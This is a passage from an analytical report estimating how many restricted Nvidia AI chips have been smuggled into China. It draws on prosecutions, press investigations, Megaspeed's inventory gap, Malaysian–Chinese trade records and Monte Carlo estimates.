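Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy, for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026, but he may have entered the plea in October, because Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes 2 November as a future date. The agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

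Sun's guilty plea makes it much harder to argue that the scheme never existed. But published accounts of the plea give no number of servers, and Liaw's lawyers will presumably argue that Sun has an interest in helping the prosecution. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). In June the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and might have to hand over documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). EconoTimes now lists his next court date as 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

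The identity of the Chinese customers is also disputed. The Department of Justice's summary of the indictment doesn't name them. Tom's Hardware reports that the pass-through buyer was a Thai company and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Super Micro says it has cooperated with the authorities. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced that an internal investigation had led to dismissals in its sales, technical support and business development departments. Singapore said on 13 November that it was looking into possible false declarations over server purchases and that Super Micro had given it only limited help, which the company disputes. Singapore is also investigating the cloud company Megaspeed.

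### Operation Gatekeeper and Hao Global

The Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. The US attorney in Houston called this the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

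Most of the $160 million worth of chips in the Hsu case probably never left the country. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports, from court documents and prosecutors, that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from a supplier in North Carolina but paid only $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that the US attorney said at a news conference that the authorities had kept roughly another $100 million worth from going overseas. Since Hsu had paid for only a third of what he sought, much of that $100 million may have been unfilled orders. Adding the full $160 million to an estimate of China's stock would overstate this case about threefold.

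The chips from the first sale, which was worth $10.8 million, went to Singapore in November 2024 and from there to Hong Kong. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

Operation Gatekeeper, the investigation that caught Hsu, also led to charges against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. An undercover agent watched them do it at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and the next day agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment, which therefore never added to China's compute.

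Agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash across the operation. Prosecutors said both men had dealt with a Hong Kong logistics company, and linked Hsu to it too. They would not say whether any foreign government was involved or what the buyers did with the chips. A judge was due to sentence Hsu on 18 February 2026.

### Janford Realtor, Earthmade and a failed order

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never completed a property deal. Prosecutors allege that its two owners and two other men used it between September 2023 and November 2025 to buy Nvidia chips for China, shipping them through Malaysia and Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four exports. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents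 stopped the other two, which consisted of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The case is small, since 400 A100s amount to about 130 H100e by the conversion that ChinaTalk's figures imply, but it is one of the easiest to use in an estimate because prosecutors count chips instead of dollars.

The case against Greg Lui, who owned Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, is much larger. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. Prosecutors say that Lui and others sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Those payments cover less than three-fifths of the alleged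 total.

One order in the Lui case is unusually well documented. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 servers with H100s, costing about $7.6 million in total, and a packing list for shipping them to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. An email from the time is better evidence of arrival than a later estimate, but no court has yet tested this one. The order also makes up less than 3% of the alleged $300 million.

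In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said that Lui had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. If prosecutors can prove this, it would be unusually direct evidence that the state itself obtained smuggled chips, since the other cases mostly concern companies or unnamed buyers. However, the account of the charges in NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* refers only to buyers in China.

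In a fifth American case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with seeking restricted chips from a Californian hardware company to ship through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that English ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, of which 600 allegedly contained restricted chips. One company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and the group then tried and failed to order another 500 servers. Measured by orders, the group looks like a bigger smuggler than Hsu, but it apparently sent nothing to China.

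### The Keelung indictment

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought the island's first known case against the black market in AI chips on 24 August 2026. They allege that the defendants organised the shipment of 74 servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the B200, to China through Japan and Indonesia. The authorities seized another 56 servers before they could leave, so 57% of the 130 servers in the case allegedly got through.

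Taiwan has indicted nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and two senior Super Micro employees, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. The headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number at eight. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "core figure" and are seeking a five-year sentence for forgery and breach of trust. Taiwan has accused neither company of wrongdoing.

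Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, previously said he saw no evidence of AI chip smuggling. Hsu's and Sun's guilty pleas make that position hard to maintain. The company now argues that smuggling isn't worthwhile, because it doesn't service or support diverted systems, and large installations are likely to fail without that help. This is a reasonable point about what smuggled chips can do, but Nvidia has an interest in making it. The prosecutors' papers contain little about how the servers performed in China.

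### Russia, Iran and chipmaking tools

Nearly all the major AI chip prosecutions concern China. In the Gatekeeper case, the Department of Justice says that some chips went to destinations other than China and Hong Kong, but it doesn't name them. Fortune noted in March 2026 that Super Micro had previously violated export controls in a case involving Iran. That case predates the AI chip rules and isn't evidence that Iran has a stock of AI chips.

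The evidence on Russia concerns a different kind of chip. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American, according to Gerut. Most were cheap, common parts such as microcontrollers. Their presence in the weapons shows that Russia can get embargoed goods through intermediaries, but they don't add to its capacity to train or run large models.

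American authorities have also pursued companies that supplied chipmaking equipment and design technology. In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a $252 million civil penalty against the toolmaker Applied Materials, which had illegally shipped $126 million worth of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Like smuggled chips, the equipment went first to a country where the export looked ordinary. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million to the bureau, along with fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department. It admitted that employees had transferred design technology to a Chinese university.

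### What the schemes have in common

In most of these cases, the chips were ordered, or were said to have been ordered, by a company in a place that could receive them without a licence. False paperwork named a permitted user. The chips then moved on, usually through Southeast Asia and sometimes Hong Kong, while the money came from China or intermediaries. Some sellers may have been deceived, but prosecutors say people working for the suppliers took part in the Super Micro and Keelung cases.

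The first sale is often the only one in which the seller can check the buyer's claims. After that, Nvidia and the server maker may not know where the chips are, and chips correctly recorded as delivered to Malaysia may be in China a few weeks later.

Washington has started to close these routes. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes. The first four countries all appear in the cases above. Japan, part of the alleged Keelung route, is not on the list. Smugglers could also look for new transit countries, so the known routes may become a weaker guide to future shipments.

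### How many chips the cases account for

The table lists what the defendants ordered or tried to get separately from what prosecutors say they diverted. The arrival column is stricter and includes only what a guilty plea or verdict supports.

| Case | Chips | Ordered or sought | Allegedly diverted to China | Shown to have arrived | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | H100, H200, B200 | about $2.5 billion of servers | at least $510 million of servers | no quantity, though Sun admits the conspiracy | Sun guilty; Liaw pleads not guilty; Chang at large |
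| Hao Global | H100, H200 | $160.8 million | about $50 million | some shipments, by guilty plea; $50 million is the prosecutors' estimate | guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan | Nvidia chips | no total published | no total published; over $30 million seized | none | charged in late 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | A100, H100, H200 | 400 A100s, 10 supercomputers, 50 H200s | 400 A100s | none | charged in November 2025 |
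| Lui and Earthmade | A100, H100 | no separate total | over $300 million of servers | none | charged in September 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | A100, H100, A800 | 1,250 servers | none | none | charged in March 2026 |
| Keelung | B300 | 130 servers | 74 servers | none | indicted in August 2026 |

Converting the alleged diversions into H100e requires a price, and the Lui case supplies one:

1. The 27 servers for $7.6 million cost about $281,000 each. With eight chips to a server, the usual number, that is about $35,000 per H100.
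2. The alleged diversions in the Super Micro, Hao Global and Lui cases add up to about $860 million. At $35,000 per H100e, that buys roughly 24,400 H100e.
3. Janford's A100s add about 130 H100e. The 74 Keelung servers add about 1,500, if each holds eight chips and a B300 counts the same as a B200.

The total is about 26,000 H100e, or just under 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for all the compute within China's reach. If all $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to China, the total rises to about 83,000 H100e, or 3%. If that money went to eight-chip B200 servers at $550,000 each, which offer more computing power per dollar, the total would be about 102,000 H100e, still less than 4%.

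These conversions are rough, but doubling any of the prices would not change the conclusion much. The prosecutions show that organised smuggling exists and that a single network can move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. The chips in these cases fall far short of a large share of China's compute, so any claim that smuggled chips make up such a share has to rest on other evidence, or on an argument about how much smuggling goes undetected.

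The court figures may also change. According to EconoTimes, the five American cases involve 14 defendants and have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. Prosecutors have reason to announce a large number because it shows the case's importance. But they also charge only what they think they can prove, so many of their figures begin with "at least".

### Late and undetected cases

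Court records lag behind the smuggling they describe. Prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment ten months after the shipments of spring 2025, and charged the alleged Janford smugglers ten months after their last completed export. They charged Lui in September 2026 over shipments from 2023 and 2024. The order for 750 servers dates from October 2023, almost two and a half years before the charges in that case. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer, told Gerut that most such investigations take years. The number of cases known at the end of 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how many chips smugglers moved that year.

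It is also hard to tell from the rise in prosecutions whether smuggling is increasing. Congress has given the Bureau of Industry and Security another $44 million to combat illegal exports, and the administration has asked for 1,077 positions in the 2027 fiscal year, which would double the workforce for export controls. More investigators could bring more cases even if smuggling stayed the same or fell.

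Most importantly, prosecutors see only the schemes that someone noticed. Most of the known cases involved American suppliers, warehouses or residents, which gave American agents records to obtain and people to arrest. They have far fewer of both when a foreign server maker sells to a foreign intermediary. The Keelung case came to court because Taiwan chose to investigate, and other governments may be less willing. The smugglers who were caught may also have been more careless or more ambitious than the rest, so their average shipment may not resemble the average shipment that got through. Estimating total smuggling from these cases requires assuming a detection rate (the share of all smuggled chips that appears in court cases or press reports), which can't be determined from court records alone.

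## Press investigations, company records and trade statistics

Prosecutors learn of smuggling mainly from sellers and shippers within their reach. Journalists and research groups have also investigated the dealers, universities and data centres in China that end up with the chips, and have compared company and customs records. They report larger quantities than appear in court cases, but their figures are less certain because no court has tested them and many rest on dealers' claims or on discrepancies between two sets of records.

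### The resale market in China

In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising what they claimed were restricted Nvidia chips, and contacted 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* reported that representatives of 11 companies said they sold or transported banned chips. Interviews like these can show that a market exists, but the number of sellers is a poor measure of its size. A dealer may advertise a server he doesn't have and look for one only when a customer pays, so several dealers can offer the same machine.

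Individual orders give a better idea of quantities. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collects several from press reports. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, and another handled an order worth $103 million. The larger order comes to $50,000 per chip, over 40% more than the price in the Lui case. Neither figure is proof that the chips were delivered, and Hsu's case showed that smugglers can order far more than they pay for.

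CNAS also notes that six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling, together totaling tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. The outlets may still have relied on some of the same sources, because few dealers talk to reporters.

CNAS then did its own search of three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, many with photographs. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, and CNAS calculated a total stock of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives that total if slightly under half were for servers, so CNAS seems to have assumed that sellers who stated no stock had as much as those who did. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Double-counted stock would make the total too high, while chips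 sold directly to large customers without being advertised would make it too low.

A Chinese start-up founder also estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. CNAS takes his estimate from a *Financial Times* article which reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Low rents could reflect either plentiful supply or weak demand, and the founder may only have been repeating what others in the industry were saying.

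The *Financial Times* had stronger evidence in July 2025, when it reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. Its reporters drew on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to TweakTown's *$1 billion NVIDIA AI GPU black market smuggling ring unveiled by investigation*. Contracts are much better evidence than advertisements because they commit both sides to a price and a quantity. Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces allegedly sold B200s, H100s and H200s in ready-to-install racks the size of a large suitcase. Each rack cost about $489,000, at least 50% above the average American price.

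The markup affects how many chips the $1 billion represents. If every rack held eight B200s and the total reflects Chinese prices, the money bought about 2,000 racks, or 41,000 H100e. At American prices, it would have bought about 61,000 H100e. Both figures exceed the roughly 26,000 H100e that prosecutors allege smugglers diverted in all the cases with usable numbers. The $1 billion and the prosecutors' cases may include some of the same chips, because the three months probably include the weeks in April and May 2025 when the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent $510 million worth of servers to China.

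American officials estimated that far fewer restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, only about 25,000, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation from the same month. That is close to the total in the court cases, so the officials may have counted mainly shipments they could trace. The *Financial Times*' $1 billion alone would buy 16,000 to 25,000 B200s. If both figures were right, most of the smuggling until then would have happened in a single spring, which is hard to believe given the orders reporters had found in 2024.

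Bloomberg reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings for data centres in the western Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, where local governments approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. The companies involved hoped to install about 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. By June 2025, at least seven projects were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services. People familiar with the American investigations and with China's black market doubted that any network could smuggle over 100,000 such chips, and Nvidia objected that asking for chips online is not the same as building a data centre. The approvals are good evidence that developers expected to get restricted chips, or wanted officials to think so, but the planned chips can't be added to a count of chips in China.

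### University contracts and shipping records

Public procurement is better documented, although the quantities are tiny. The American research group C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. The chips were part of larger contracts, many with regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

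Not all of the purchases are evidence of smuggling. One example in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* is a state research institute that bought four A100s. Nvidia could sell that chip to China until October 2022, so a reseller may have supplied old stock or second-hand cards that had entered the country legally. The same is true of the two A800s that Shanghai Maritime University wanted, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The university had also only published a tender and not yet chosen a supplier. A contract for an H200 or a B200 would be harder to explain this way, because neither chip was on legal sale in China at any time in 2025.

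C4ADS believes its count is almost certainly too low. It examined about six months of records and counted only chips named in them. Minzu University of China, for instance, bought a "facial recognition server", a description that doesn't identify the chips inside. The search is therefore more useful for identifying buyers than for estimating a national stock. It shows that institutions close to the state still sought Nvidia hardware through unofficial sellers.

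C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip H100 server in the Lui case, so all 50 would amount to fewer than 400 H100s.

An earlier search by the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, on their way to two Chinese companies. On one route, A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch went through Taiwan to the Vietnamese company Etron, and from there to a company of the same name in Suzhou. Some of these shipments may be among C4ADS's 50.

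Both groups could find only goods that an exporter had described more or less honestly. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers have told reporters that they label shipments as tea or toys. Such searches are therefore likely to miss the more careful smugglers, so the small totals are weak evidence that little smuggling took place.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

The largest unexplained quantity of chips involves Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. The company began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025*. It took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to Huang Le Ltd, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who later became Megaspeed's chief executive. By November 2023 an entity owned by the Singaporean businessman Tan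 Yong Pong held the shares. But Singapore's government, which began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, said in November 2026 that Huang had been one of the company's key controllers.

Between 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to Crypto News Navigator, which cites Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell generation. Purchases on that scale are believable given Megaspeed's accounts, in which total assets rose about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion.

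When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centres, it reportedly catalogued only about 86,000 chips, which leaves some 50,000 unaccounted for. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, puts the difference at tens of thousands. The missing chips would amount to about 50,000 H100e if all were of the Hopper generation, or 125,000 if all were B200s. The latter figure is almost five times the diversions alleged in the court cases.

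The missing chips may have gone to China, but there are other possible explanations. Chips that arrived after Nvidia's last check couldn't have been in its count. Others may have been in warehouses until a data centre was ready. Servers that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear twice in the combined customs records. Megaspeed may also have resold some of the chips to buyers who were allowed to have them.

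Tom's Hardware reports that American officials noticed a mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia learned at some point after 2024 that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect some of the chips at Megaspeed's sites. Those chips may still have been in Southeast Asia, but a company with nothing to hide would normally have wanted the supplier of its most important equipment to see them.

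The $2 billion figure often associated with Megaspeed needs the same caution as Super Micro's $2.5 billion. When the *New York Times* published its investigation in October 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that the company had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly let Chinese companies use them or re-exported them to China. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* used the $2 billion figure for the chips moved into China instead of the company's total purchases.

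The chips that Nvidia did find also matter, because Megaspeed leases capacity at many of its sites to Alibaba, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. A chip leased to Alibaba in Malaysia counts toward China's usable compute even if it is never shipped to Shanghai, though shipping it there would make the access more secure.

According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent money to Megaspeed in 2024 through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year. A Chinese company therefore had a financial claim on hardware that customs records would assign to Malaysia. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

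### The investigations and Jensen Huang's testimony

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

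Shipments may have continued anyway. The *New York Times* has reported that Speedmatrix received large deliveries of Nvidia chips for another eight months, either from Nvidia or through third parties, and that the chips then went to China. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed, which would explain the deliveries but not what happened to the chips afterwards.

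In the autumn of 2026 the case became a political scandal. The *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), and that American officials suspected her of passing information to Beijing. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. That day Todd Blanche, the head of the Justice Department, said the department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. Two sources told Reuters that the evidence so far pointed to someone who shared information rather than a trained agent. Beijing rejects the allegation. Settling whether she was a spy would not establish how many chips Megaspeed diverted, if any.

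Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal transfers. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025. On the day Jensen Huang resigned, it announced that an American law firm would carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to the Associated Press. Checking serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records could settle much of the dispute over the 50,000 chips. The law firm would have to test the machines as well as read their labels, because the Super Micro case involved replicas. Outsiders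 would also have reason to doubt a count that Megaspeed pays for.

On 23 November the Commerce Department placed Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology. The department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced computing products, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. A judgement about risk requires less evidence than a criminal charge, so the listing doesn't establish that diversion took place.

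Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day, after American officials convinced it that he posed no national security risk, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) quotes him as blaming "sources of leakages" along a vast supply chain. His admission matters because Nvidia had long been the most prominent source of denials, but he gave no estimate of the quantity.

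Huang conceded less about Megaspeed, saying that Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips but was still investigating whether it or its affiliates had done so. He added that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had stopped sales after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Because Nvidia could not complete its inspections, its failure to find proof is weak evidence of Megaspeed's innocence.

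Two days earlier, in a closed session with House members, Huang had been unable to say how many chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, according to the committee's summary in the Greek news report *Τα πέντε βασικά σημεία της κατάθεσης του Τζένσεν Χουάνγκ στο Κογκρέσο* (Newsbomb). The obvious way to check the 136,000 figure in the customs data would be to compare it with Nvidia's records of direct sales and the server makers' sales records. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Teter testified on 2 December, and that lawmakers said afterwards he had contradicted Huang and left them doubting how strictly Nvidia complied with the rules.

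### Blackwell chips in Shanghai

In late November 2026 Bloomberg traced Blackwell hardware to a data centre in Shanghai, the Yangtze River Delta Project. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 NVL72, a 72-chip rack, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14.4 million). The bank's filings included the serial number, which reporters entered into a public warranty database. They found that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A second company had described a server with the similar GB200 when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency.

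This is unusually good evidence for the presence of a particular machine. A borrower might invent or exaggerate its collateral, but an invented serial number would be unlikely to match the right model in a manufacturer's database. Someone could still have copied the number from a rack in another country, and Gigabyte declined to say who bought this one. The loan also isn't large enough to imply more racks. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the rack amounts to 180 H100e. That much compute would cost about 135 million yuan at the autumn's asking price for H200 servers in China, so the bank may have lent 70% of the value of a single rack.

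The rack also undermines Huang's earlier argument that these systems were too big to smuggle. A rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Local media have described the site as designed for as many as 800,000 servers, but nothing in the loan documents supports a stock of restricted chips anywhere near that size.

The link to Megaspeed is indirect. Shuoyao provides services to Megaspeed, and Alice Huang reportedly controls the parent of the second borrower. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted these servers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang*. The discovery makes diversion through people around Megaspeed more plausible, but the servers account for only a tiny part of the 50,000 missing chips.

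### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records

Economists can look for smuggling in national trade statistics without identifying the smugglers. When goods move between two countries, one should record an export and the other an import. Economists compare these records, known as mirror statistics, and look for trade that appears in only one of them.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Dealers in Malaysia have reason to hide restricted servers from local officials, especially because Washington has asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, as Malaysia's trade minister told the *Financial Times* (Fortune, 2025). Chinese importers have less reason to hide them, because Chinese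 customs officers aren't bound by American rules, although Beijing has since restricted some Nvidia chips itself.

If the whole $3.2 billion difference was spent on restricted chips, it would have bought about 91,000 H100e at the price in the Lui case, or about 131,000 at the rack price the *Financial Times* found. Epoch AI says only that the data are consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The data don't establish that smuggling caused the gap, because records of lawful trade often disagree too.

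Differences in valuation are the easiest innocent cause to rule out. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods, and exporting countries usually don't. Even if this added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would rise to only $0.66 billion. A dealer might also declare the American price on export and a Chinese price 50% higher on import. That would raise the figure to $0.9 billion, leaving $2.9 billion unexplained.

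Differences in customs codes could explain more of the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures. For example, a Malaysian exporter might declare a machine as computer parts while Chinese customs classifies it as a server, so the missing trade should appear in Malaysia's exports of parts to China. An analyst can test this by adding up the trade under all the related codes in each country's data. If the gap nearly disappears, classification is the likely cause.

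Re-exports are the hardest innocent cause to rule out. Importing countries commonly record goods as coming from the country that made them, even if they arrived from somewhere else. If a Malaysian factory assembles a server and sells it through Hong Kong, China may count it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. This could produce a gap of almost any size between the two countries' figures. Finding the missing servers among Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong would explain the gap, but it wouldn't prove that the trade was legal, since Hsu's chips also went through Hong Kong.

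The servers may not have held restricted chips. The customs category includes ordinary machines without AI chips, and Nvidia could legally sell the H20 to China for much of those two years. A high average value per machine would suggest AI hardware, since an ordinary server costs far less than one with eight H100s, but an H20 server could cost about the same as one with banned chips.

Epoch AI's numbers therefore rule out valuation as the main cause, but they can't by themselves rule out re-exports or legal servers. Epoch AI's interpretation is more credible because several known smuggling cases, including the Lui case, involve Malaysia.

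Rising imports into Malaysia are much weaker evidence. Taiwan exported about $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from about $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. But Malaysia was building data centres, and buyers had reason to hurry because they still expected the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government later dropped, to apply from May 2025. The Malaysian servers in China's records averaged about $160 million a month, less than a tenth of what Taiwan exported to Malaysia in March 2025. Even if smuggling explained the entire trade gap, most of the hardware could have stayed in Malaysia.

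### Overlap between the largest figures

Megaspeed's missing chips, the *Financial Times*' $1 billion figure and the Malaysian trade gap may include some of the same chips. A server could enter Malaysia as one of Megaspeed's imports, leave without an export record and end up with one of the dealers whose contracts the newspaper saw. If the three figures cover separate chips that all reached China illegally, the total is about 180,000 to 320,000 H100e. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 91,000 to 131,000. If Megaspeed's missing chips and the Malaysian gap both have innocent explanations, only the 41,000 to 61,000 H100e from the *Financial Times* remain. Even the highest of these totals is about 11% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China can use.

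## Estimates of the number of smuggled chips

Analysts who estimate the total from known cases also have to estimate how much smuggling went undetected. CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have each tried to do this using Monte Carlo simulation.

The method is useful when the inputs to a calculation are uncertain. Suppose an analyst believes that China has between 40 and 150 dealers in smuggled chips, and that each sells between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The analyst decides how likely each value in the two ranges is. A computer then picks a value for each input at random, multiplies them, records the answer and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's estimate). The middle answer is the median, and the range that contains the central 90% of the answers is the 90% interval.

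Running more rounds makes the result smoother but adds no information about smuggling. If the analyst is wrong about the number of dealers, every round will contain the same error. The interval therefore shows how uncertain the analyst is, and the true number of smuggled chips can lie outside it.

### From alleged cases to a total

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, published on 29 April 2026. It covers chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025, but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI calculates the total in two ways, from the chips that leave legal supply chains and from the chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

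The first calculation starts from twelve alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of the total comes from two cases, the Super Micro orders (about 141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed's missing chips (about 111,000). The next largest are Aperia, with about 10,000 H100e, and Li Ming, with about 5,600. The combined value of the Aperia and Li Ming cases, $390 million, matches that of a Singapore case that CNAS also cites. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips. The list excludes attempts known to have failed, such as shipments that were seized.

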